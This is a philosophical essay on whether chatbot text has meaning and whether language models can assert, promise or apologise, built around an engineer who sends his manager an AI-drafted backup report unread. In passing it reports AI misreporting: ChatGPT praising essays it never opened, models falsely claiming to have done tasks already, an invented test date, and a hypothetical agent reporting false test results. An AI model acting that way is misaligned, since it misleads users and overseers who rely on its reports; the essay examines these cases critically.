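Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, consider the narrower question of whether a model's words refer to things in the world. They imagine coming across "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in two ways. In the first, ants crawling through sand happen to trace the words. In the second, Luke, a logic student, sends them in a text message after reading a one-sentence article. Luke is wrong, because Kurt Gödel proved this, but his message is still about Peano, while the ants' trail isn't about anyone.

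Luke's knowledge cannot explain the difference, because the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is actually true of Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen say the history of the name explains it. Luke got "Peano" from an article, whose author got it from other people, in a chain that leads back to Peano himself. Philosophers call this kind of view externalist because much of what determines a word's reference lies outside the speaker's head. Likewise, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm".

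The text that models train on has a history too, because it consists of words people used to talk about Peano, elms and backups. A model's lack of contact with those things therefore doesn't stop its words from referring to them, just as Luke's ignorance doesn't stop his.

On Mandelkern and Linzen's account, a word's history helps a model refer only if the model counts as part of the community that uses the word. The model might also need a minimal intention to use words as that community does, like the intention a small child has but can't describe. They leave open whether a model can have such an intention, and they don't claim to have proved that its words refer.

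Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a history of use is not enough without such an intention. They cite Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, who imagined someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. The owner learned the name through a chain of speakers that leads back to the emperor, but is not talking about the emperor when calling the aardvark. Stone and Stojnić answer that the owner has coined a new word with an old spelling, which a model that continues a text about Waterloo has not done.

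In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) argue that a model's words could refer even if the model is not part of the linguistic community. Its output can derive its meaning from human writing, they say, just as a photocopy of a book is meaningful although the photocopier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a photocopy keeps its meaning because the machine reproduces the author's text unchanged, whereas a model writes new sentences. They also imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but different meanings. A model trained on that community's writing would end up with the same internal numbers as a model trained on English and would produce the same text, so they conclude that models do not respond to meaning. An externalist can accept that the numbers would be the same and still hold that the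 two models' words would mean different things, because the words would have different histories.

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises a different worry, that reference may look "too thin" if it consists only of a historical link between a model's output and an object. In the backup message, for example, the history of the word "backup" connects it to backups in general, but no amount of training text connects it to the one that the engineer's company made last week.

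The engineer's prompt can make that connection. He typed "the backup", meaning a particular one, and the model repeated his phrase. When Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss "tall", they set aside cases in which an output is "piggy-backing" on the user's prompt, so even they might accept that the model's phrase refers to the backup the engineer meant. He never mentioned a day, so "Tuesday" has to get its meaning some other way.

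### Changing the theory to fit machines

In an earlier book, *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever argue that philosophers should revise their theories of meaning to cover speakers that aren't human. In their example, a bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because an AI system called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness, and the bank shows her the network's calculations, which don't answer her question. Cappelen and Dever compare this with examining a banknote's fibres to find out why it is valuable. The note's value comes from how people use it, and the score's meaning comes from the records that developers used to train the system and the job that the bank gave it.

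So far this is externalism, but Cappelen and Dever think existing versions are modelled too closely on people. For example, an externalist might say that a man's visual experience represents a snake because his ancestors evolved among dangerous snakes, an explanation that can't apply to SmartCredit because it has no ancestors. They propose dropping the details peculiar to humans and keeping the general pattern, in which a system's surroundings and history give its states their content. They suggest that a name in a system's output refers to the main causal source of the information the system associates with that name from training.

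Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the most famous Muhammad in the training data might be a boxer. If a bank's system then told a customer called Muhammad his credit score, its message would be about the boxer. This is a serious problem for a rule based only on training. The same problem arises with "the backup", whose causal sources in the training text include thousands of backups at other companies. A revised theory would have to take into account the occasion on which a system is used, as ordinary theories do for people. It might then differ little from Stone and Stojnić's view, which requires no special theory for machines.

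### Playing along with the machine

People learn a lot from chatbot text, which is hard to explain if the text is meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's explanation is that readers supply an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker produced the text. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat can. On their view, nothing makes "bat" in the answer refer to the animal. But the reader assumes that the answer is relevant to the question, gives "bat" the meaning that would make it relevant, and learns that bats can fly.

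In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) had already developed a more detailed account of this kind. He holds that chatbot outputs are literally meaningless but have meaning within a game of make-believe, with the text as a prop, like a doll that children treat as a baby. One of his examples is ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was alarmed when his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she used it. He took this as a sign of delusion. Mallory thinks it more likely that she was playing along and wanted privacy, much as people cry at a play without believing that anyone has died.

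People can still gain knowledge from the game. "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is literally false on Mallory's view, because Siri says nothing, but a friend who hears it can learn when to arrive. A pocket calculator doesn't intend anything by the marks on its display either. People learn from it because the marks reliably match the results of real sums, while the letters spelled out on a Ouija board have no such link to facts. How far a user should trust a chatbot therefore depends on how its designers built it and what they trained it on.

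This may well describe the engineer, who knows that he is using a machine and goes along with its conversational style. It doesn't describe the manager, who thinks that the engineer wrote the message and so isn't pretending anything when she tells finance about Friday. Mallory accepts that people who take a bot for a person are mistaken, but that leaves the manager's side of the exchange largely unexplained. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that someone who reads words in an ant's trail will admit, when pressed, that the trail means nothing, but a manager who learns that a chatbot supplied "Tuesday" will probably say that the message was wrong rather than meaningless.

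### Is an unchecked "Tuesday" false or empty?

Suppose that the engineer ran the test on Monday, told the chatbot only that the backup was fine, and sent its draft unread. Most people would call the sentence about Tuesday false. Stone and Stojnić point out that anyone who says this assumes that the sentence means something. A sentence can be false only if it represents the world as being a certain way, which a trail left by ants does not do. Anyone who calls the date a "hallucination", the usual term for a plausible detail that a model has made up, assumes this too. Stone and Stojnić's main example is a conversation in which ChatGPT praised a writer's essays without having opened them, and their criticism of ChatGPT depends throughout on what its sentences meant.

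Hattiangadi and Schoubye can avoid the assumption by describing hallucinations as sentences that are false "on their most natural interpretation". They can then say that the manager's reading is false and the text itself is neither true nor false. Stone and Stojnić find this sort of paraphrase cumbersome, but a cumbersome paraphrase can still be correct, so the fact that people commonly call chatbot text false doesn't refute the argument by itself.

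Even under this paraphrase, a model's text can have sentence meaning as defined at the start. Nearly all English speakers who read "We tested the backup on Tuesday" will use the conventions of English to reach the same natural interpretation, and the definition requires no more than that. For a recipient, the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to call that interpretation the meaning of the text or something that readers bring to it.

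The ambiguous words don't make the sentence meaningless either. If the company has two backups and nothing settles which one the message is about, the sentence is still false if nobody tested either on Tuesday. There might be no answer to whether it is true only if someone tested one backup and not the other. "Tuesday" is among the clearer words in the message, since in a report about the past it normally means the most recent Tuesday.

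It also matters that the engineer sent the message, because Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument is about the outputs of models, and the manager is reading something a person sent. The engineer hadn't read the words, but he knew that he was sending his manager an update in English about the backup. That arguably gives him the lightweight intention that Mandelkern and Linzen describe, to use the words as other English speakers do, whatever they turned out to be. The case for meaning is therefore stronger for the message in the manager's inbox than for the same text in the chatbot's window, and it is right to call the message's claim about Tuesday false.

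The manager still doesn't know what the engineer meant. The nurse who received the doctor's text understood every word of "Don't forget the test at 4pm", but didn't know it was about a child's test at school. Likewise, the manager understands from the message that the test supposedly took place on Tuesday, but she doesn't know whether the engineer would have said Monday if asked, or whether he had any day in mind.

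## Can a language model assert or promise?

People often utter meaningful sentences without asserting them. An actor delivers a line, a pupil copies out a sentence to practise spelling, or, in an example from Williams and Bayne's *Chatting with Bots* (2024), somebody says "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone. A sentence such as "We tested the backup on Tuesday" can be false even if nobody has asserted it. Austin distinguished between uttering meaningful words (a locutionary act) and what people do in uttering them, such as asserting (an illocutionary act) (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

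So the engineer's chatbot may have produced meaningful words without asserting anything. If it did assert that the test took place on Tuesday, he has its word for the date, as he might have a colleague's, and could pass the date on as something he had heard. If chatbots can't assert, he has only a sentence on his screen, and any claim that reaches the manager must come from a person.

### What makes a sentence an assertion

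Philosophers disagree about what assertion adds to a meaningful sentence. Some explain it by what causes the speaker to say the sentence. Grice required the speaker to intend to produce a belief in the hearer, and Bernard Williams wrote in 1973 that assertion involves "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe". On Williams's account, liars can make assertions, but anything incapable of beliefs and decisions cannot.

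Others look at the effect an assertion is supposed to have. For Robert Stalnaker, asserting something means proposing to add it to the common ground, the information that the people in a conversation take for granted. What a chatbot says can easily become part of the common ground. If it says "Tuesday", a user who doesn't know the date will plan around that. But people also plan around what a stopped clock shows, so an effect on the audience can't be enough by itself to make something an assertion.

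The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts descriptive accounts of assertion with normative ones, which treat norms as essential to the practice. On Timothy Williamson's normative account, one should assert only what one knows. His rivals propose belief, justification or truth instead. A person who breaks the norm has still asserted something, but improperly. Other uses of words have different norms. *Assertion and Belief* (2026), a study of language models, for example, treats reading aloud as requiring only that the reader say what is printed, whatever the reader believes. Brandom's theory is also normative but concerns what an assertion commits the speaker to afterwards.

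A chatbot that supplies an unfounded date seems to break several of these norms, but it can break them only if they apply to it. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes a model that tells a user "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar, and concludes that the model made an unjustified assertion. A stopped clock also gives the wrong time without justification, but nobody accuses it of asserting improperly. Anyone who thinks chatbots assert needs to explain how they differ from the clock.

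### Can anyone penalise a chatbot?

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an entity can assert only if its outputs have a descriptive function and the agents it interacts with can sanction it, a test that most people pass and clocks fail.

An output has a descriptive function if its job is to say how things are. Butlin and Viebahn think that outputs lack this function when a model has only been pre-trained, that is, trained to predict the next token. Such outputs have at most the job of being probable. "Tuesday" is a probable continuation of "We tested the backup on", whether or not anyone tested it. Developers usually then train the model further (fine-tuning), and some of this training favours answers that are correct or that agree with a source. Butlin and Viebahn accept that the outputs of a model trained in this way may have the job of being true.

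Butlin and Viebahn hold that an asserter must be open to sanctions, because they see assertion as a social practice that depends on norms. The sanction they have in mind is a loss of credibility. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* expresses the same idea less formally, as staking one's reputation. This sanction works only if other people keep track of how credible the asserter is, the asserter is sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility is bad for the asserter. Butlin and Viebahn consider two earlier chatbots, Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's Sparrow. Users can keep track of how often such systems are right, and human ratings influence the systems' answers, so the systems may count as sensitive. But losing credibility isn't bad for them, because "such systems do not have interests of their own".

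Butlin and Viebahn illustrate the point with a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its reliability and it responds to their reports, but it seems wrong to say that it asserts the temperature or that pressing the button punishes it.

The usual ways of dealing with a chatbot's mistakes don't clearly sanction the model. If a user corrects a date in the chat, the model computes its next reply from text that includes the correction, and will probably retract the claim. But the underlying network normally stays the same, so another user can get the same mistake later. Retraining changes the network, but recalibrating a thermometer also changes it without punishing it. Withdrawing the model from service is more drastic, but it most obviously hurts the company, which loses customers. It would be a sanction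 on the model only if the model had a stake in staying in service.

It is harder to settle whether an AI system could have such a stake than whether a thermometer could. Butlin and Viebahn say that a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about some properties of itself or its surroundings, but as Williams and Bayne note, they don't give a full account of what interests are. For example, an agent with the goal of finishing a data migration might need people to give it passwords. If it reports false test results, people will stop giving it passwords and it will fail. One could describe that as bad for the agent, or as a malfunction that is bad only for the people who wanted the migration done. The second description seems more natural for current systems, but the objection to chatbot assertion then depends on that judgement about interests being right.

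### Assertion by degrees

Williams and Bayne think it is a mistake to demand a yes-or-no answer to whether chatbots can assert. They begin with reasons to take chatbot assertion seriously. People use chatbots largely because the answers are informative often enough. Chatbots also seem to switch between different acts, such as telling a story and answering a question, and a false sentence is an error in a factual answer but not in a requested short story. Unlike thermometers, chatbots respond to challenges much as people do, by defending a claim, explaining it, avoiding contradiction and withdrawing it if the evidence goes against them.

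Williams and Bayne also take seriously the objections that chatbots don't understand their words, lack beliefs and intentions, can't keep track of what other people think, and don't relate to the norms of assertion in the right way. They respond by comparing chatbots with toddlers. When a parent asks what a toddler did today and the child says "zoo!", the child has done something very like asserting, despite having a shaky grasp of the word and little idea of a reputation for honesty. Losing credibility isn't bad for toddlers in any robust sense either. Williams and Bayne call such speakers proto-asserters, because what they do has only some of the features of assertion, or has them only partly. They put chatbots in the same category, though with a different mix of strengths.

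Some of Williams and Bayne's evidence comes from inside the models. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found patterns of internal activity in two of Meta's LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activity along these patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. So the models had something like a belief, which influenced what they wrote. Williams and Bayne found the evidence that models can track other people's thoughts weaker and called this ability "at best brittle", but they were judging the models of 2024.

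This also gives Williams and Bayne a reply to the comparison with a thermometer. A thermometer can't explain its reading, switch to fiction or represent anything abstract, so it lacks most of the abilities that make chatbots resemble speakers. If engineers gradually added those abilities, they expect people would become less sure that the thermometer asserts nothing.

Mitchell Green and Jan Michel object that nobody asserts, promises or bets to a degree. Williams and Bayne have the stronger argument about abilities, because children do acquire them piecemeal. But calling a message a proto-assertion doesn't settle what its recipient is entitled to. When a child says "zoo!", parents don't book a taxi on the strength of it, or ask the child to make amends if it turns out to be wrong. A finance department that has to shut down its system on Friday needs to know whether it can hold someone to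 the date, and knowing that the date came from something that nearly asserts doesn't answer that question.

### Respect, commitment and the airport loudspeaker

Some authors say that machines can assert. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller think machines do so differently from people, and call the result "quasi-assertion". They ask why an announcement over an airport loudspeaker should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does. Passengers hear the same words, spoken for the same purpose, and learn the same thing. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever suggest that existing theories of assertion are too closely tied to human beings and that philosophers could find a more abstract notion that fits machines. Williams and Bayne reply that Cappelen and Dever would first have to produce such a theory and show that it is better than the current ones. Philip Nickel also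 thinks machines can do much of what speakers do, but he finds it absurd to hold a computer accountable for its assertions. He says responsibility lies with people or companies, or with nobody.

*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari, 2025) responds to the loudspeaker argument by denying that passengers learn from the employee and the computer in the same way. When one person successfully tells another something, they are working together. The speaker has what Almotahari calls discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. When people work together, anyone who receives this respect owes it in return, because otherwise they are free-riding on the other person's effort.

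Almotahari then argues that a user who closes a browser tab while a chatbot is still replying owes it nothing, whereas someone who walks away while a colleague is in mid-sentence owes the colleague an explanation or an apology. If the chatbot had discursive respect for the user, the user would owe it respect in return, so Almotahari concludes that it has none and therefore cannot cooperate or assert. Some users feel that they should be polite to chatbots, and Almotahari compares them to video-game players who feel uncomfortable about hurting a virtual dog even though they know it isn't real.

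The closed tab does seem to show that users can't wrong a chatbot, probably because, as Almotahari says, rudeness can't hurt it. It less clearly shows a lack of cooperation. A system that can't be hurt could still reliably work out what a user wants to know and answer accordingly. Such a system would come close to having discursive respect, going by the definition alone. Almotahari excludes it by insisting that nothing plays the same role as respect unless it creates a duty to reciprocate. People who believe machines can assert are unlikely to accept that requirement. Almotahari also uses "assertion" in a technical sense, for one way of passing on knowledge, and accepts that people can learn from chatbots in some other way, perhaps as they learn from reliable clocks.

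Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues more generally that nobody can be morally responsible without being able to bear commitments. Bearing commitments requires thoughts that mean something to the thinker and the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own. A person who intends to keep a promise understands that she is the one who has to keep it, and can later recognise that she failed. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a cold room has malfunctioned rather than made a mistake in this sense, and its reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. Keshet argues that language models are like the thermometer in this respect. They compute probabilities and the software samples a token, which introduces randomness but not a decision that belongs to anyone.

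Keshet is right that a random draw isn't a choice. But if the software always took the most likely token, nothing would be random, and we would still have to ask whether the model chose its answer. That depends on whether the calculation behind the probabilities involves anything like weighing reasons, and the use of sampling doesn't rule that out. Keshet also writes that developers don't use sampling during training, which is true of pre-training but not of reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and the training process rewards the better ones. The argument from ownership is stronger, because nothing in a chatbot's ordinary operation amounts to treating last week's answer as its own and bearing the consequences.

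Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, reaches a similar conclusion from the work of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Habermas holds that a speaker implicitly claims that what she says is true, that it is appropriate for her to say it, and that she is sincere. Each claim depends on the speaker's relation to the world, to other people or to her own mind, and Monti argues that chatbots lack all three relations. For the backup message, server logs could support only the claim to truth. A model with access to them could cite them to confirm that the test took place, but they couldn't establish that the engineer had the authority to announce a switch on Friday or that he meant to make it.

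### The gap when users blame the chatbot

Most of these critics conclude that responsibility for a chatbot's words must lie with people. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, thinks this often leaves nobody responsible. The commitments people take on by speaking are owed to particular people. If a friend tells you the bank is open on Sundays and it isn't, the friend owes an explanation to you, not to everyone. Löhr argues that users can't make sense of a conversation with a chatbot without ascribing such commitments to it, because they can only describe what it does with words like "said", "promised" and "apologised".

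Löhr imagines Alexa 2.0, a household assistant that learns from its owner over a year. If it sends socks when the owner ordered chocolate, Amazon owes the owner an apology, and the assistant is only the channel. But if it wrongly says that the sun is shining, or agrees to turn on the oven at six and doesn't, Amazon can reply that the device is working as advertised and is still learning. No engineer controlled or could have predicted what it said. The owner wants an answer from whoever said it, but the only candidate is a machine that can't be answerable. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap. Either chatbots don't really perform speech acts, which leaves people with no language for what chatbots do, or people need a broader notion of responsibility that covers chatbots. Löhr prefers the second option.

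The argument explains well why people scold chatbots, but it gives weaker support for the claim that nobody else is responsible. Companies can accept responsibility for errors they can't predict individually. A parcel firm that loses a parcel owes compensation to that particular customer, even though it couldn't have known which parcels it would lose. The lack of other words doesn't prove much either. Almotahari points out that people say the printer "says" the ink is low, and nobody expects the printer to defend the claim. The gap in responsibility is also smaller in the manager's case than in the kitchen, because a person chose to send her the message.

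Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, suggests that disputes about whether models speak conflate different dimensions of meaning and agency. That seems right about assertion. A fine-tuned chatbot can give information and defend it when a user objects, which is much of what people want from an asserter. But accounts of assertion based on sanction or commitment require speakers to put something of their own at risk, and as far as anyone can tell, a chatbot doesn't. On those accounts, current chatbots don't fully assert, and no one has vouched for the "Tuesday" that the engineer reads on his screen.

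### Promises that nothing will keep

A promise needs more than an assertion does, because someone has to do something later. The philosopher John Searle held that a promise presupposes the speaker's ability to perform the act. Chatbots often fail to meet this condition in a way that people rarely do. A chatbot that says "I'll remind you tomorrow" may be unable to do so because it runs only when the user types something.

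Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, measured how often AI systems make empty commitments. They define a commitment by who owes the action, who is owed it, what the action is, what triggers it, when it is due and what would cancel it. A commitment is empty if nothing in the system's tools or settings could carry out the action when it falls due. A person who promises insincerely can still change their mind and keep the promise, but a system can't keep an empty commitment, and an observer can tell this from the system's configuration when it makes the commitment.

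Four small models with openly available weights were given 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning". When the models had no tools and no information about their situation, 45.9% of the replies failed. In 37.2% the model promised something it had no means of doing, and in 8.7% it claimed to have done it already. Requests to remember something for next time had the highest failure rate, 82%, though this figure includes a second version of the test in which the model played a customer-service agent. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of replies, mostly because it said openly that it couldn't do what the user asked. GPT-6.1 Sol also classified the replies, including its own. Human annotators found that it counted too many replies as failures, but even after the strictest correction the small models failed at least 31.5% of the time.

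Adding a scheduler, which lets the system act at a later time, reduced the small models' failure rate to 14.8%, though some still said "I'll remind you at 9 am" without using it. When the models had no tools, telling them explicitly that they ran only when the user wrote cut failures to 25%, but this made no difference when they had the scheduler. Better models and software can therefore remove most empty promises by making the words match what the system will do, but this doesn't show that the system has an obligation to anyone.

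Some definitions of a promise don't require that. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) belongs to an engineering tradition called promise theory, which defines a promise as a one-sided statement of intent that creates no obligation for anyone. A machine with a scheduler can easily make promises of this kind. But if "We will switch over on Friday" were only a promise in this sense, and Friday passed without a switch, the manager would learn that the forecast was wrong but would have no grounds for complaint.

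Normally, only the person who received a promise can release the promiser from it. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested whether AI agents follow this rule in a simulated workplace chat. One colleague asks the agent to do something once a condition is met, for instance to book a room once the agenda is final. The agent agrees, and later someone cancels. Without instructions about who could cancel, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the task in 83% of runs when an uninvolved colleague told it to. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, still carried out the task in 69% of runs when the person who had asked for it cancelled it directly, often after replying that it understood.

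Wei and colleagues corrected much of this. A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy from 50% to 81% on a strict measure, which also requires telling the person concerned when a delegate cancels. When agents kept a written ledger of their commitments, four of the five models tested stopped carrying out cancelled tasks. Both changes helped the models keep track of promises, which an office assistant must also do, even for promises the boss made. None of the models had made the promises in the experiment. The researchers wrote the agent's promise in advance, in the same words for every model, and the models continued from that point.

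Tang and colleagues' study of empty promises excludes text that an agent writes on the user's behalf, such as a drafted email, because it carries no commitment of the agent's own. The pasted message "We will switch over on Friday" is text of this kind, so even a chatbot that could make promises wouldn't have made this one to the manager.

### What an apology requires

Suppose the engineer discovers the mistake and complains to the chatbot, which replies that it is sorry for the confusion about Tuesday. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue that such a reply is at most a rote apology, like a bank's recorded apology to callers on hold.

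They compare it with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, the weightiest kind. Smith lists twelve features. Several concern what the apology says. It must get the facts right, name each harm, and identify the principle that makes each one wrong. A chatbot can often produce words like these. Other features concern the person apologising, who must have the standing to accept blame, must feel regret and mean what they say, and must commit to making amends and not doing it again. Smith treats the list as an ideal, so lacking some of the features doesn't prove that something isn't an apology.

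Magnus and colleagues therefore add arguments about agency. An apology is performative, meaning that it does something rather than describes it, and it needs a speaker who can think of the wrong as *mine*. They doubt that training on text full of the word "I" is enough to give a model such thoughts. An apology also repairs a relationship, and whoever accepts it assumes that the other party is accountable and can credibly commit to behaving better. One user began a new conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by saying that an earlier answer had cost them $130. Copilot couldn't identify that answer, but it said that it was really sorry and understood the frustration, asked what the topic had been, and added that it wanted to help make things right.

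Some of these arguments are stronger than others. Children also learn "I" from other people's use of it, so where a model got the word shows little. Developers could train a model not to apologise to everyone who complains. Magnus and colleagues accept that a chatbot would give users useful information if it apologised more for serious errors and refused to apologise when it had been right. The point about amends is harder to answer. Copilot could not repay the $130, and a better answer next time wouldn't show that it had kept a resolution. Make-believe doesn't help much either. A user can learn when a film starts by pretending that a chatbot has asserted it, but pretending that the chatbot is sorry mostly teaches the user about an imaginary character.

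### Memory and agents that work for days

Part of the case against chatbot apologies is that chatbots forget. Magnus and colleagues observe that many keep nothing once the user closes the window, so they can't sustain a relationship or carry out a plan. This limitation applies to particular products and is becoming less common. An AI agent may now work on a task for days, using stored notes, logs and a scheduler that restarts it.

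Such an agent comes closer to asserting than the chatbot that filled in "Tuesday". Suppose it ran the restore itself, recorded the result and reported it to the manager under its own name. She could ask which backup it restored and how many warnings appeared, and get an answer based on what happened. If she found an error, it could correct the record and warn the finance department. It could give reasons for its claims and withdraw those it can't support, which is much of what an assertion commits a speaker to do on Brandom's account. It could also make promises it was able to keep, since the scheduler would let it act on Friday.

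Memory does less to meet Butlin and Viebahn's demand for sanctions. A stored note that the manager no longer trusts the agent's reports would make the agent more sensitive to its credibility, and perhaps more careful, but the self-calibrating thermometer also keeps a count of complaints. The demand is met only if losing her trust is bad for the agent, and a longer record of her distrust doesn't make it so. Storage also isn't enough to meet Keshet's requirement that an agent regard its actions as its own, since a system can retrieve a log entry about its own past action as easily as one about somebody else's.

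The ledger experiments suggest that whether an agent's promise is kept depends more on the ledger than on the model that made the promise. If the agent has promised to do the switch on Friday and the company replaces the underlying model on Thursday, the new model can read the ledger and carry out the switch, just as the models in Wei and colleagues' experiment carried out promises they hadn't made. If the company deletes the ledger instead, the original model may do nothing on Friday. Either way, the manager depends on the people who keep the agent running and its records intact, and they are the ones she can complain to if the agent fails.

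## Whose commitment is a message that AI wrote and a person sent?

If nobody can hold a chatbot to "Tuesday", the manager's best hope is to hold the engineer to it, since he sent the message. He didn't write the words, but politicians regularly answer for speeches they didn't write. In 1988 George H. W. Bush told the Republican convention, "Read my lips: no new taxes," in a speech that the speechwriter Peggy Noonan had drafted. When Bush agreed to a tax increase two years later, voters blamed him, not Noonan, for breaking the promise.

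Office letters worked in a similar way. An executive might tell a secretary to "thank them and say no", then sign whatever the secretary wrote. If the secretary signed instead, they added "p.p." to show that they were signing for someone else. Some letters were marked "dictated but not read" to warn that the sender had not checked the typed version. Pasted AI text usually has no such mark.

Readers often aren't told that a book was ghostwritten either. In the early 1990s the basketball player Charles Barkley complained that he had been misquoted in his own autobiography, which a journalist had co-written. People still tell the story as a joke, and it is funny because they expect someone whose name is on a memoir to take responsibility for its contents.

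A bank's form letter about a new interest rate commits the bank, although nobody wrote it for the particular customer who opens it. The recipient of a sympathy card knows that a stranger wrote the verse, and is touched because a friend chose, signed and posted the card. Crooked Timber's *The text is not the product* argues that how appropriate it is to use AI depends partly on what the text is for, such as conveying facts, showing that one knows them, fixing legal liability or forming social bonds. The bank's letter mainly fixes a formal position, and the card maintains a friendship. The backup message is a harder case than either because it has to convey facts and also show that the engineer knows them.

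Composing a text and answering for it are separate matters. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) argues that writing a text down is neither necessary nor sufficient for being its author, since copying out the Bible does not make someone its author. Some professions also require authors to take responsibility. According to *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), the Association for Computing Machinery expects all of a paper's authors to know that it is being published and to take equal responsibility for it.

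In most of these precedents, the person who answered for the words knew roughly what they said, or the recipient understood the arrangement. When the engineer pastes a message unread, the engineer doesn't know even roughly what it says, and the recipient doesn't know that it was sent that way.

### Speaking through someone else

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* analyses assertions that one party makes on behalf of another. When Donald Trump accused Barack Obama in 2017 of tapping his phones, Obama denied it through a spokesman, Kevin Lewis. Lewis's statement committed Obama just as if Obama had made it himself. Lewis didn't have to believe the statement, and Obama could have been asleep when Lewis made it. If a spokesman passes on something that the person he speaks for knows to be false, that person is the liar.

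Ludwig requires that the principal authorise the spokesperson and that the audience understand the arrangement, including who has the authority to speak. He compares the spokesperson's role to that of a rook in chess. A piece of wood can serve as a rook only because both players treat it as one.

Ludwig says that a spokesperson who chooses her own words is like a ghostwriter and commits her principal only to the gist of what she says. In a 2015 interview about the US plan for defeating Islamic State, Marie Harf of the State Department said, "I think there's a few stages here." Her answer committed the administration to a plan with several stages, but not to any claim about what Harf thinks. A principal can also disavow details more specific than anything he intended. Ludwig's example is a claim by Sean Spicer, Trump's press secretary, that Hitler had not used chemical weapons. Nobody took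 this to be the administration's position.

This rule would suit the engineer. He asked the chatbot to say that the backup was fine and the switch was coming soon, so he could disavow "Tuesday" and "Friday" as details the model chose. But the manager didn't know that anything like a spokesperson was involved, so she had no reason to treat "Friday" as someone else's loose paraphrase of "soon". Ludwig's condition about the audience isn't met, so the message he sent unread is not a proxy assertion. She takes it as the engineer's own statement, and he can't claim the latitude that people allow a spokesperson.

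The pronouns support this reading. Ludwig points out that if Lewis had said "neither I nor any White House official under me", people would have taken him to mean himself. In the backup message, the manager takes "we" to mean the engineer and his team, as she would if he had typed it himself.

Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can use AI systems to generate proxy assertions on their behalf. As Williams and Bayne report their view, someone who reads out a script only conveys the principal's assertion. Someone free to interpret the principal makes her own assertions about what the principal believes, and other people can sanction her if she gets them wrong. A chatbot that drafts messages doesn't fit either description well. It was interpreting when it turned "fine" into "restored cleanly", but on Butlin and Viebahn's account nobody can sanction it for interpreting badly. Garcia-Godinez,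 in *Proxy Responsibility* (2026), treats what a principal and a proxy do together as an intentional collective act, which would also exclude a chatbot that has no intentions.

Williams and Bayne object that in most conversations with a chatbot, there is no obvious principal for it to speak for. This is a good objection to treating all chatbot output as proxy assertion, but it is much weaker when a person sends the output to someone else, because the sender is then the obvious candidate for the principal.

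### Six ways to send the same message

The table applies Goffman's three roles to six ways the engineer might get the backup message to his manager. The principal is the person whose position the message states.

| What the engineer does | Animator | Author | Principal | What he means | What the manager can hold him to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits a draft based on his notes | Engineer | Engineer and model | Engineer | All of it | All of it |
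| Reads a draft and sends it unchanged | Engineer | Model | Engineer | All of it, perhaps loosely | All of it |
| Skims the draft | Engineer | Model | Engineer | The gist and whatever he noticed | All of it |
| Pastes it unread | Engineer | Model | Engineer, as far as she can tell | "Fine" and "soon" | All of it, unless he corrects it in time |
| Lets an agent send it | Agent | Agent's model | Engineer, if he authorised such messages | At most a general instruction | What he authorised, and what he later lets stand |
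| Quotes it as Claude's | Engineer | Model | Nobody | That Claude wrote this and it is worth reading | The accuracy of the quotation |

In the edited version, the engineer gives the chatbot his notes: "Restored Sunday's backup to spare server Tues, no warnings, switch Fri if finance agrees." The chatbot's draft leaves out the condition about finance, and he puts it back, as an executive did when correcting a secretary's letter. If the manager calls, he can tell her which backup he restored and what he saw.

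Approving a draft without changes can be just as good. Grice's analysis of meaning does not require the speaker to have composed the sentence. If the engineer reads "Tuesday", knows that it is right and presses send, he means it. The risk is that he will accept words he would never have chosen. Suppose the restore produced forty harmless warnings and he reads "cleanly" as "it worked". The manager, who knows how he normally uses the word, concludes that there were no warnings. She can fairly complain, even though he read the whole message.

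A sender who skims the message takes in only parts of it. He may notice "Friday" because he has been worrying about that date, and miss "Tuesday" altogether. A week later, he may not be able to say which parts he took in.

In *Proxy Agency* (2017), Ludwig describes giving someone a power of attorney to manage his investments. He then counts as buying whatever shares the agent buys, but he doesn't intentionally buy those particular shares. Likewise, the engineer who pasted the message unread counts as having told his manager "Tuesday", although he didn't intentionally tell her that. Whether he has also committed his team, as "we" suggests, depends on whether he had the authority to speak for it, and he would need that authority even if he had typed every word.

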